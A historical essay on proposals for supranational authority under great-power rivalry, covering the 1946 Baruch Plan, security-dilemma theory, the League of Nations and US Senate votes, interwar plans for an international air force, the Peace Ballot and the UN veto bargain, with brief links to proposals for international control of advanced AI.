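# Great-Power Rivalry and Proposals for Supranational Governance, from the League of Nations to Advanced AI

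## Supranational authority, great-power rivalry and windows of opportunity

Supranational governance is government by a body whose decisions bind states, including states that voted against them. Several times since 1914, leaders and publics have backed international institutions with real power over states, but that support then collapsed.

The most far-reaching official offer came in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch, the US representative to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan to put atomic energy under an international body (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The Baruch Plan was based on a US government report from three months earlier. According to OSTI's *International control*, a US Department of Energy history, the report proposed an "Atomic Development Authority" with a worldwide monopoly over most major areas of atomic energy. The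 Soviet Union rejected the plan, and within five years such ideas were no longer politically viable.

People in the 1940s called such arrangements "international control", and the phrase also suits some current proposals for AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some analysts want to concentrate advanced AI research in an international monopoly along the lines of the 1946 plans. Their main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. (Official US texts need care here: since 2026 the government has used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general.)

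The question of whether an opportunity like that of 1946 could arise for AI is too vague to answer. The term "international body" covers very different institutions, and a rival government or a legislature can still reject a plan that a president supports.

### Kinds and degrees of authority

In a supranational arrangement, states give up the right to veto and agree to follow majority decisions, according to the University of Portsmouth's *Sovereignty intergovernmentalism and supranationalism* (2013), though each must first consent to this. Under an intergovernmental arrangement, each state can refuse. The European Union uses both. On many economic questions, such as rules for goods sold in the common market, a large enough majority of governments can adopt a rule that the outvoted governments must also apply. On military and foreign policy, which Carleton University classes as intergovernmental,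 a government that objects can generally stop the decision.

Scholars do not fully agree on what "supranational" means; Andersson, in an article on the definition, found that many treat majority voting as part of it while others reject this outright. The practical test used here is whether a decision binds a state that voted against it. A veto, by contrast, lets a single state block a decision. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has one, so the council can impose decisions on most of the world's states but not on those five.

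How deeply a body reaches into what states do matters as much as how it votes. The following scale of authority is this reference's own device, not a standard classification:

1. **Communication between states.** Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963.
2. **Limits each state checks by its own means.** Between the world wars the naval powers capped their largest warships, which rivals could count through espionage.
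3. **Limits with international inspection.** Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.
4. **International ownership of the dangerous activity.** The Atomic Development Authority would itself have controlled the facilities and materials needed for a bomb.
5. **A general government above states.** In 1939 Lionel Curtis, a founder of the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London, called for a commonwealth of all nations, a speech that opens Rosenboim's *The Emergence of Globalism*, a history of mid-century ideas about world order.

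Levels 1 and 2 need no supranational body. At Level 3, inspectors may answer to an international agency, but governments still decide whether to respond to a violation. Level 4 is a much bigger step, but it covers only one of a state's activities.

### How rivalry limits agreement

A great power is a state so strong that nobody can enforce an international rule on security against it without risking major war. Great powers are rivals when each treats the others' gains in strength as a threat. Their rivalry makes agreement harder in several ways that build on one another.

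Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined the dilemma as the fact that many of the means by which a state increases its own security decrease the security of others. This can happen even when neither side wants war. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states often lack such purely defensive options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to protect its shipping, and any such navy could also seize German trade and colonies. The British saw Germany's fleet as a purely offensive weapon and often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

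Jervis analysed the problem with simple games in which each of two states either shows restraint or arms. What matters is how a state ranks the four possible results:

| Result for one state | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 1st | 2nd | 2nd |
| It arms, the rival does not | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Both arm | 3rd | 3rd | 4th |
| The rival arms, it does not | 4th | 4th | 3rd |

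The Stag Hunt is the hopeful case because both states like mutual restraint best, but they may still fail to achieve it. In an invented example, a state values mutual restraint at 10, arming alone at 8, mutual arming at 4 and restraint alone at 0. Restraint is then the better choice only if the state thinks the rival is at least two-thirds likely to show restraint too. If restraint alone is instead valued at −20, because an unarmed state might not survive, the required confidence rises to about 92%. This is why Jervis held that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, arming is the better choice whatever the rival does, so confidence in the rival's restraint doesn't help.

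Concern for relative gains pushes rivals towards that harder game. A state concerned with relative gains judges a deal by whether it gains more than its rival, rather than by whether it is better off in absolute terms. The Open University's *China and the USA* quotes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's point that even large gains for both parties do not bring cooperation if each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities. A deal worth 5 to one side and 3 to the other is good for both in absolute terms, but a state that cares only about the gap will refuse the 3, even if both sides would keep their word.

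Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concern over relative gains seriously hinders cooperation between two rivals but has a much weaker effect among more than two. It was therefore a greater obstacle to agreements between Washington and Moscow in 1946, and is a greater one between Washington and Beijing now, than it would be in a world with many comparable powers.

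Then there is cheating. The obvious remedy is inspection, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why states so seldom use it. If one side could simply open its territory, fear of secret arming should not block a deal. Their answer is the transparency-security trade-off: inspection open enough to catch cheating may also show the other side where to strike. In their model, one state can arm and the other watches. Without inspections, a deal is possible only if

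$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,(W - V)$$

On the left, $S$ is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or war, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward. The bracket is the chance that cheating is detected, either because the new weapons appear (probability $\lambda$) or because spies and satellites notice the effort first (probability $\tau$). The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gain from being newly armed ($W$) over being caught and punished ($V$), less the cost $k$ of trying. The factor $\delta$ discounts the future. Inspection helps by raising the chance of detection, but it can also give the inspecting side a military advantage so large that it breaks the deal to exploit it. Where this trade-off is severe, no degree of openness can sustain the deal.

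Coe and Vaynman found this pattern in the Cold War, when most agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor on its own. The superpowers mostly stayed at level 2 of the scale because level 3 exposed too much. They agreed to inspections in the rare cases where they judged the trade-off mild.

A related difficulty is the staging problem, in which either side may quit a disarmament plan midway with an advantage. Jervis recommended breaking one large exchange into many small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct and loses little if the other defects. Some disarmament plans are hard to divide this way. One state may have to open its territory before the other gives up its weapons, and whichever side moves first is exposed.

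If inspectors catch a great power in a violation, nobody can act against it without unacceptable consequences. E-International Relations' *Introduction to International Governmental Organisations* explains that UN punitive measures require the members of the Security Council to agree, which leaves power with the states, especially the strong ones. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US research institute sceptical of arms control, says Washington is usually reluctant even to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The institute also doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical to their aims. Jervis, in a separate essay on arms control, wrote that the possibility of war cannot be eliminated without a world government. But world government is level 5, which requires the most from the states least willing to accept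 it.

### When rivals have more to gain from agreement

None of this makes agreement between enemies impossible. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states. (The total flatters the record a little, because it includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles.)

The main reason for hope is that an arms race likely to ruin both parties gives each more reason to accept restraint. In the example above, if the value of both arming falls from 4 to −18 while the value of being exploited stays at −20, the confidence a state needs in its rival drops from 92% to 50%. For Jervis, the best situation is one in which a state can survive if the other side cheats but suffers heavily if cooperation breaks down altogether.

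Rendall and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, because the racers risk war, defeat, and human loss of control over the technology itself, a danger absent from earlier arms races. Unlike the first state to build the atomic bomb, a state that builds a superintelligence it cannot control gains nothing by winning the race. If both governments believed this, arming while the rival does not would no longer be the most attractive outcome for either, and the Prisoner's Dilemma would become something closer to a Stag Hunt.

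This depends heavily on whether policymakers believe in the danger, and Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. Jervis pointed out a further problem with shared catastrophe, which is that when both sides dread a breakdown above all, the game can turn into Chicken. The side that more convincingly threatens to let talks fail can then extract concessions from the other.

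Beliefs about a rival can change quickly, and Vaynman argues that such changes often make a deal possible. When domestic upheaval makes a government hard to read, its adversary may go from near-certainty that it would cheat to roughly even odds. The adversary still doesn't trust the government, but it may now find a closely monitored agreement worth trying. Vaynman's opening case is the 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the two sides signed while each was unsure where the other's politics were heading. The feasibility of a proposal therefore depends partly on its timing.

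### Policy windows

The best-known account of such timing comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who based it on US health and transport policy and published it in 1984. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines the problem stream as the recognition that something needs government action, often after a major event, and the policy stream as the development of proposals. The third stream is politics, the conditions that make leaders willing to act. The three may briefly line up, and a stalled proposal can then get onto the agenda. Kingdon called this a policy window, after the launch window of a space flight. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, "policy entrepreneurs", who invest time, energy and resources in promoting a change, join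 the streams together.

A proposal therefore usually has to exist before the window opens. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, and that most windows close unused. The atomic case fits this pattern. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) lists seven proposals for control of atomic energy between July 1944 and June 1946, the first two of which came before anyone had exploded a bomb. The wider mood was also favourable. Rosenboim reports that "world order" reached its peak frequency in English-language books in 1945.

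Kingdon's idea describes how one government's agenda changes, so it needs some care when applied to agreements between rivals, which require favourable conditions in at least two capitals at once. DeLeo and colleagues also report criticism that many applications of the idea lack rigour and fail to define their concepts consistently. The obvious danger is circular reasoning, where a historian judges whether a window was open by whether a reform followed.

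A definition that does not depend on the outcome avoids this problem. Here, a window of opportunity is a limited period in which governments seriously consider a proposal they would normally dismiss as unrealistic, and in which the proposal has broad elite and public support. Elites are people who can shape policy directly, such as officials, legislators, leading scientists, company heads and religious leaders. A window can open and close without producing any result. Why windows open is disputed, and the historical cases can be used to test the rival explanations.

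### Four tests of feasibility

Arguments about whether a proposal is "realistic" often run together four separate questions.

One test of an idea for supranational authority is whether a government officially proposes it. Kingdon's theory was built to explain when this happens. International control of atomic energy passed this test in 1946. Passing shows little more than that the idea has become respectable within one government, since a government can propose a plan it expects others to refuse.

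The security dilemma, concern about relative gains and fear of cheating obstruct proposals for supranational authority mostly when rival powers decide whether to accept them. The Baruch Plan failed at this stage. The report it drew on had relied more on transparency and cooperative security than on immediate punishment, so, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes, the design depended on US–Soviet cooperation from the start.

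Governments can sign an agreement that a national legislature then refuses to ratify. President Woodrow Wilson helped design the League of Nations, but the US Senate kept the United States out of it.

**Does it last?** The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three East-West security treaties that are now abandoned: the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. In 2023 Russia also suspended its participation in the transparency arrangements of New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The intermediate-range missile treaty had passed the other three tests and lasted about three decades. The underlying difficulty, which Jervis identified in 1978, is that even leaders committed to an arrangement cannot bind their successors to it.

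## The League of Nations and the interwar plans for an international air force, 1914 to 1937

The campaign for a league of nations began within weeks of the outbreak of war in 1914. In Britain, a small group of liberals chaired by the former ambassador James Bryce had drafted a scheme by February 1915. Member states would take their disputes to a court or a council of conciliation, and would not fight until six months after the council had reported. If one of them attacked another in breach of these rules, the rest would aid the victim. The group wanted neither a world state nor a federation, but its members still argued fiercely about whether a league should use force at all.

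The American counterpart, the League to Enforce Peace, was much larger. Its founders met in Philadelphia in June 1915 and included A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, and William Howard Taft, a former Republican president. Tri-College Libraries' *League to Enforce Peace Collected Records* lists its aims as a league of nations, a world court and mandatory conciliation. The organisation had support in both parties. According to the proceedings it published as *Enforced Peace* (1916), the programme of its first national assembly included both Woodrow Wilson, the Democratic president, and Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican senator who later led the opposition to Wilson's League of Nations.

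The programme's boldest clause, which Georgia State University reproduces, required members to use "both their economic and military forces" against any member that went to war before submitting its dispute. It did not require them to enforce the verdict, so a state that had waited, argued its case and lost could apparently still fight. For this reason American Foreign Relations' *Internationalism* argues that the organisation had little inclination to enforce anything. Wertheim (2012), in *The League of Nations*, sees more ambition in the wartime plans. He writes that the largest pro-league groups in the United States and France wanted states to settle disputes in court under threat of military action, and that the British and American architects of the actual League rejected this legalism. The wording of the American clause fits the reading in *Internationalism* better. Any member could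 also veto a new rule of international law by dissenting within a set period. On the scale of authority the programme is at level 1, communication between states, although its promise to use force was unusually strong.

Even that promise divided the movement. *The United World Federalists*, Yoder's history of the later American campaign for world government, recounts that the prospect of military sanctions drove many pacifists to a gentler rival, the World's Court League. Lodge came to object for a different reason, arguing by early 1917 that a league would place American forces at the service of other nations, according to Milestone Documents' *Speech on President Woodrow Wilson's Plan for a World Peace*.

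### Article 10 and the Senate

Lodge came to object mainly to Article 10 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, which formed part of the Treaty of Versailles. Under Article 10, members agreed to protect one another's territory and independence against outside aggression. The League's Council would advise on how to do this, but its decisions generally had to be unanimous, so every Council member had a veto, whereas only five states have one in the UN Security Council. Since the United States was to have a permanent seat, no foreign majority could have ordered American troops anywhere. The League was therefore intergovernmental and, like the American programme, mostly at level 1.

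Opponents nonetheless argued that Article 10 handed the government's war powers to the Council, according to the history site Roads to the Great War (2023). The legal claim was weak, but they had a point, because a country that has promised to defend every League member's borders can refuse only by breaking its word.

Arizona State University's *Wilson, Fourteen Points and Lodge, Speeches on League of Nations* (2021) separates the treaty's opponents into two camps. The bipartisan "Irreconcilables" wanted no treaty at all. Lodge's Republicans accepted a basic league but demanded "reservations", written conditions that would limit what the United States had agreed to. Lodge was not an isolationist, and according to Teaching American History, he wanted to rebuild the European balance of power.

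On 19 November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty with 14 of Lodge's reservations by 55 votes to 39. According to findingDulcinea, Wilson had ordered his supporters to vote against this version, and the Irreconcilables joined them. Lodge's Republicans and the Irreconcilables then defeated the treaty without reservations by 53 to 38. The following March, senators voted 54 to 26 for a new text of the reservation on Article 10. Under this text, recorded in Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 261*, the United States took on no obligation to protect any other country by military force or economic pressure. The next day, 19 March 1920, the treaty with reservations won a majority of 49 to 35, seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

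One common explanation of the defeat is that the American public had turned away from the world. Nobody can check this directly, because scientific opinion polling did not yet exist, and the surviving evidence is poor. Roads to the Great War counts thirty-two state legislatures that passed resolutions in favour of the treaty. The main history of the movement, Bartlett's *The League to Enforce Peace* (1944), says that the cause had won enthusiastic support throughout the country by 1919 and that a small minority thwarted it. But the resolutions did not commit the legislatures to anything, and Bartlett published while Americans were debating whether to join the next such organisation.

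The elections are not decisive either, because Republicans won the Senate in 1918, before the Covenant existed, and the presidency by a landslide in November 1920, eight months after the Senate's final vote on the Treaty of Versailles.

The roll calls fit much better with a different explanation, that most senators wanted some form of league but could not agree on which. In November, 38 senators voted for Wilson's version and 39 for Lodge's. If hardly anyone voted for both, as Wilson's orders suggest, then up to 77 of the 96 senators would have joined on one set of terms or the other. Subtracting Wilson's 38 supporters from the 55 votes against Lodge's version, and Lodge's 39 from the 53 against Wilson's, leaves between 14 and 17 senators who opposed the League on any terms. They could not have blocked the treaty alone, because that takes a third of those voting.

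The margin was smaller still in March, when 84 senators voted and the treaty fell seven votes short of the 56 it needed. Macmillan's *The Fight for the Treaty* describes Democratic senators urging Wilson to accept Lodge's terms. Wilson, partly paralysed by a stroke, replied that the reservations cut "the very heart out of the treaty" and sent word from his bedroom that the senators should hold firm. The League to Enforce Peace split on the same question. Yoder notes that Taft was ready to accept the reservation on Article 10, but the rest of the executive committee was not.

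A compromise might well have brought the United States into the League, although Lodge (1919), in *The Senate and the League of Nations*, had also required three of the four main allies to accept his reservations in an exchange of notes. But in the version that came within seven votes of passing, the United States promised nothing under Article 10. On the recorded votes, a league with a claim on American forces never had a Senate majority.

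Great-power rivalry had little to do with this defeat, since the United States did not fear the states it would have joined in the League, but the effect on rivalry in Europe was serious. In 1919 France had given up its demand to occupy the Rhineland permanently in exchange for a British and American promise to defend it against Germany. The American promise also lapsed when the Senate failed to ratify it, and Britain then withdrew its own, as Davies (2004) recounts in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*. For the next decade France looked for another guarantee, and an armed League was one option it considered.

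### Aviation as a problem for the League

Aircraft made the old argument about force more urgent. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a senior British minister and former prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". He said the only defence was to kill enemy women and children faster than the enemy killed yours. This is about the worst form of Jervis's security dilemma. Instead of asking for more bombers, Baldwin spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing the world's air forces and putting civil aviation under international control (Holman, 2009, *World police for world peace*).

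The plans also covered civil aviation because an airliner could carry bombs. If governments scrapped their bombers and kept their airlines, the country with the most large airliners would have had the strongest air force. A ban on bombers would therefore have achieved little without control of civil aviation. A paper by the conference's own experts for the League of Nations (1932) held that internationalising civil aviation would serve both world security and "indubitable economic interests".

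The historian Waqar Zaidi traces these plans, and the atomic ones that followed, in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021). He calls the outlook behind them technological internationalism, a loose consensus that the machine age required international government by technical experts. Chesterman's review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) summarises Zaidi's account of the aviation scheme, in which airlines would bind the world together through trade and communication while an international air force kept the peace. Supporters included Clement Attlee, later Britain's prime minister, Field Marshal Allenby, and the French politician Pierre Cot, whose pamphlets on an international police force are listed in Zaidi's bibliography. *The Economist* was wary of French ambitions but called the case for internationalisation "overwhelming".

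Its wariness was reasonable. Chesterman notes that many of the early schemes assumed the world's air force would consist of particular countries' services, often the author's own, flying an international flag. A rival power therefore had to consider which country's pilots would fly the planes. Some schemes also drew on experience of controlling colonies from the air.

### The French plan and the Geneva conference

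The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, and its delegates spent the first days receiving enormous petitions. The Evening Post (1932), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that a lorry carried the signatures of eight million members of women's organisations through the city. The Spectator (1932) remarked that the delegates probably agreed with the petitioners and envied people whose responsibility ended with signing their names.

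On 5 February André Tardieu, the French war minister, surprised the conference with a plan to arm the League. The text, which appears in Derechos' *Defining International Aggression* (1932), sorted military aircraft by weight but left the limits blank, as x, y and z tons. States could keep light aircraft without conditions. They could keep medium bombers only if they pledged them to the League for joint action against an aggressor and accepted permanent League inspection. The heaviest bombers would go to the League, which would decide where to station them and who commanded them.

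Under the civil half of the proposal, only an international service under the League would have been allowed to build or fly large airliners, and the League could have requisitioned the service's whole fleet at any time. France also offered a brigade, a light naval division and a group of aircraft for a standing police force. A state that came under unlawful bombing could take back the aircraft it had pledged as soon as it notified the League. None of this would take effect until every party had ratified the final convention.

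The inspected bombers are at level 3 of the scale. The League's own bombers and airliners are at level 4, international ownership of the dangerous activity, which makes the plan the closest interwar forerunner of the Atomic Development Authority of 1946.

France may not have been sincere about the plan. Davies found a private note in which Louis Aubert, who helped write the plan, called its central idea of common action against aggressors "unreal". Aubert wrote that the plan was "real as a tactic" because simple ideas could captivate world opinion. The plan had little chance in any case, because the British cabinet had decided in December 1931 to give no security guarantees in Europe beyond those it had already made. Britain ignored the plan at Geneva. According to the Evening Post, the Italians called it a transfer of armaments rather than disarmament.

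Other plans followed over the next thirteen months. The levels in the table are approximate.

| Plan | Main terms | Level | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tardieu, France, February 1932 | Heaviest bombers and large airliners go to the League | 4 | Britain and the United States would give no new security commitments |
| Brüning, Germany, April 1932 | Germany may double its army to 200,000, and keeps its limits on "offensive" weapons if others adopt them | 2 | Tardieu did not come to discuss it, and Brüning lost office a month later |
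| Hoover, United States, June 1932 | Arms spending falls by a third, with no bombers or tanks | 2 | Britain rejected most of it, and France objected that it ignored security |
| Paul-Boncour, France, November 1932 | Continental armies become militias, with heavy weapons under international control | 4 | Germany was absent, and Britain and the United States did not take it up |
| MacDonald, Britain, March 1933 | France and Germany reach equal land forces within five years, under a supervisory commission | 3 | France wanted to test the supervision first, and Germany walked out |

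Davies argues that France conceded more than any other great power, although British writers long blamed it for the failure. The plans themselves seem to support him. By September 1933 France had dropped its demand for British and American guarantees and its plan for an international army, and had agreed to destroy its heavy weapons after a four-year trial of the inspection system. Britain and the United States moved very little from their opening positions.

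The trial period exposed the staging problem. French intelligence knew that Germany was already breaking the Versailles limits, including by training pilots in the Soviet Union, so France wanted proof that inspection worked before it gave up its advantage. But Germany would then have spent four years under inspection while France kept its guns, which the British general Arthur Temperley compared to releasing a convict on parole. Both countries' objections were fair, and no order of steps could have satisfied both.

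Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the day before the conference reconvened, and his appointment probably mattered more than any detail of timing. In Jervis's games, a government that wants to expand does not rank mutual restraint first, so no reassurance about the other side will change its choice. Germany withdrew from the conference on 14 October 1933 and then from the League.

The air proposals also met resistance unrelated to Germany from Britain and the United States, although neither country feared the other much. In February 1933 Britain proposed abolishing military aviation and placing civil aviation under international control. The American delegate replied that his country's geography made international control of civil aviation neither feasible nor desirable, according to *Regulation of Aviation*, a press report from the time. Britain insisted on an exception for "police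 bombing" in remote territories, which made it "the laughing stock of Geneva", according to a historian quoted by Davies.

The conference may have had a chance of a modest agreement, at level 2 or 3, in the spring of 1932, when the American secretary of state and the British prime minister both thought Brüning's terms a basis for a settlement. It is much harder to find a moment when a League air force was possible. The conference adjourned for good in June 1934. A year later, an MP asked the British government to revive the plan for an international air police. Anthony Eden replied for the government that this would serve no useful purpose until there was a wider understanding (Hansard, 1935).

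### The Peace Ballot

Japan had meanwhile shown that a great power could break the League's rules without any member imposing sanctions. In September 1931 its army began to seize Manchuria, in north-eastern China. The League sent a commission of inquiry, and in February 1933 its Assembly voted to reject Japan's claims. Japan announced the next month that it was leaving the League.

British supporters of the League feared that their own government would lose interest too. Between November 1934 and June 1935, the League of Nations Union, the main British pressure group for the League, led an unofficial national vote called the Peace Ballot under its president, Lord Cecil. Half a million volunteers carried forms from door to door, and anyone aged 18 or over could answer. WCIA's *'Wales Tops the Polls' in the 1935 Peace Ballot* connects the vote to Manchuria, the failed disarmament conference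 and Germany's departure.

The final count was 11,627,765 forms, from about 38% of those eligible. Livingstone's official history, *The Peace Ballot* (1935), breaks down a slightly earlier total of 11,559,165. The percentages below are shares of that earlier total, and the few doubtful or pacifist answers are not shown.

| Question | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should Britain remain in the League? | 96% | 3% | 1% |
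| All-round reduction of armaments by international agreement? | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| All-round abolition of national military and naval aircraft by international agreement? | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| Ban on making and selling arms for private profit, by international agreement? | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| If a nation insists on attacking another, should the others combine to stop it by economic and other non-military measures? | 87% | 5% | 7% |
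| And, if necessary, by military measures? | 59% | 20% | 20% |

The organisers usually left out blank answers, which raises support for military measures to 74%. That support came from a little over a fifth of all adults who could have taken part. Cecil argued that the forms were a fair sample of the whole electorate because the majorities were much the same whether turnout was high or low. *Peace Ballot The Final Figures*, a press report of the count, shows that turnout ranged from 12% in King's Lynn to 86% in Montgomeryshire. His inference is unsafe, because people who liked the League may have been more likely to fill in a form from its supporters, which would have tilted the result everywhere.

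The questions also committed voters to nothing. The organisers asked about abolishing national air forces, a limit at level 2 or 3, and not about giving bombers to the League. They named no country when they asked about sanctions. In July 1935 *The Daily Express*, whose owner wanted Britain out of the League, put a specific case to residents of a district near London that had backed military measures by 2,814 to 775. It asked whether they were opposed to using the British army under League orders against Italy, and 1,510 said yes and 119 said no, according to *The Peace Ballot and the Public* (1981). The wording was loaded and fewer people replied, so the two results do not prove that anyone had changed sides, but they suggest that support for enforcement in principle was a poor guide to support for fighting a particular war.

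### Abyssinia

The newspaper asked about Italy because Mussolini was preparing to invade Abyssinia, now Ethiopia. Cecil took the ballot's results to Baldwin, who was prime minister again, on 23 July 1935. The invasion began ten weeks later. League members declared Italy the aggressor and imposed economic sanctions, but they left out oil, and Britain and France kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. In December the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to offer Italy much of the country. The plan leaked, and the outcry in Britain forced Hoare to resign.

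Public support for the League was therefore strong enough to bring down a minister who openly abandoned it, but not strong enough to make the government risk a war. Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany, and British planners worried that in a war with Italy they would lose ships in the Mediterranean that they might need against Japan. Italian forces took the Abyssinian capital in May 1936, and the League dropped its sanctions in July.

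Italy left the League in December 1937. The only great powers still in it were Britain, France and the Soviet Union, which had joined in 1934. An international air force at that point would have been an alliance of those three against Germany, Italy and Japan.

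## The founding of the United Nations and the price of great-power membership, 1941 to 1947

In August 1941, four months before the United States entered the Second World War, President Franklin Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, called for a "wider and permanent system of general security". When Gallup (1941) asked Americans in *Join League?* whether their country should have joined the League of Nations after the First World War, 37% said yes, 37% said no and 26% had no opinion. Less than four years later, the Senate approved the Charter of the United Nations by 89 votes to 2.

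### American opinion during the war

Two-thirds of voters had opposed joining the League in 1937, so the even split of 1941 was already an improvement for its supporters. The table draws mainly on a collection of polls that the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Denver published in April 1945.

| Date | Question, slightly shortened | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| October 1937 | Would you like the United States to join the League of Nations? | 26% |
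| August 1941 | Should the United States have joined the League after the last war? | 37% |
| June 1942 | Would you like the United States to join a league of nations after the war? | 60% |
| September 1942 | If a union of nations forms after the war, would joining be a good idea? | 68% |
| Mid-1944 | If a new council or union of nations replaces the League, should this country join? | 72% |
| December 1944 | Should the United States belong to some kind of world organisation, or stay out? | 62% |
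| Early 1945 | Should the United States join a world organisation with police power to maintain world peace? | 81% |

The 19-point difference between the last two rows, which are only a few months apart, is at least partly due to the wording of the questions. The center warned that phrases such as "to maintain world peace" raised support, and it had designed the "belong or stay out" wording to be more neutral. The June 1942 question is safer for comparison because pollsters had also asked it before the country entered the war, when only 37% said yes. Most of the change therefore came within about six months of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

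This timing limits how much credit any campaigner can take. The most famous campaigner, Wendell Willkie, was the Republican whom Roosevelt had beaten in the 1940 election. He flew around the world in 1942 and described the journey in *One World*, which was published in April 1943 and sold more than a million copies within months. But support for joining a union of nations was 68% before the book and 70% two months after it. The book may have done more to persuade people that the Allies had to plan the peace while they were still fighting. The share of the public that wanted to start planning at once rose from a third in June 1942 to 59% in August 1943. Willkie also made the cause respectable in the Republican Party, which had defeated Wilson. By mid-1944, 70% of Republicans favoured joining a new league, compared with 74% of Democrats.

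The government's own campaign began in earnest in October 1944, after the first draft of the Charter appeared. According to Haynes and Ignatieff's *Mobilizing Public Support for the United Nations*, the State Department worked through unions, churches, business groups and women's organisations. It gave out about 2.1 million publications and held 335 meetings with the groups' leaders, and its radio series reached an estimated 10 to 15 million listeners. Senator Robert Taft called the campaign propaganda. Haynes and Ignatieff believe it profoundly affected public opinion, but polls showed a solid majority in favour more than two years before it started. The campaign probably achieved most by organising that majority to make its views known to senators.

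Americans also held conflicting views. In September 1943, 70% told the center that they would let a world organisation decide the size of the American armed forces, while 87% thought the country would need larger forces than before the war. In December 1944, 53% wanted the United States to belong to a world organisation with some kind of military force, but more than half of them wanted Congress to have a say in whether Americans would fight. In March 1945, 50% of the public said American delegates should pledge troops at the founding conference. Support for enforcement fell as the commitment became more specific, as it had in Britain's Peace Ballot.

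### The bargain over the veto

Because any member of the League's Council could block a decision, the planners of the United Nations wanted fewer vetoes. By 1944 the American, Soviet, British and Chinese governments broadly agreed that only the great powers should keep a veto. As James (2024) shows in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, they still disagreed about whether a great power could vote on a dispute in which it was involved.

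Diplomats drafted the Charter between August and October 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington. The Americans and British held that a party to a dispute should not vote on it, on the old principle that nobody should judge their own case. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador, demanded a veto without this exception. The Soviet Union had more to fear from the rule because, unlike the United States and Britain, it could not expect to have friends on the Security Council. Stalin also resented that the League had expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland. The October draft left the voting rule open.

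The US government was less attached to abstention than its negotiators suggested. In January 1945 Roosevelt worried privately about what would happen if the council took up a dispute between the United States and Mexico and the Americans had no vote. When the three leaders met at Yalta in February, Churchill leaned towards the Soviet view, while Anthony Eden, now foreign secretary, still opposed it. Britain also wanted a permanent seat for France, as a counterweight to the Soviet Union in Europe and a fellow colonial power, and it kept its colonies out of the UN's trusteeship system unless it chose to include them.

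The Yalta formula was a compromise on the veto. A great power would have to abstain when the council tried to settle peacefully a dispute to which it was a party, but it could veto sanctions or military action, even against itself. The veto would not apply to procedural votes. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted the formula on 7 February.

James rejects two popular accounts of the veto, a common one that blames Stalin and a less common one that calls it an American invention, and the evidence supports him. Harry Truman, who became president when Roosevelt died in April 1945, later wrote that "without such a veto no arrangement would have passed the Senate".

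When some fifty delegations met in San Francisco from April to June, the smaller states argued that the veto broke the Allies' wartime promise of sovereign equality. Herbert Evatt of Australia accepted a veto on the use of force, since the great powers would do most of the fighting, but said, "What we object to is a veto on a talking match." One of his proposals would have required three vetoes to defeat a motion. France had acted as a spokesman for the smaller states and had at first signalled that it would refuse a permanent seat, but it changed its mind. One of its diplomats pointed out that a veto could keep the council from meddling in French affairs.

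Evatt's distinction mattered, because on 1 June the Soviet government announced that a veto should apply even to discussing a dispute. Truman's envoy, Harry Hopkins, raised this with Stalin in Moscow five days later, and Stalin gave way at once. The great powers conceded nothing further. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the draft in front of the other delegations to show what defeating the veto would mean. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

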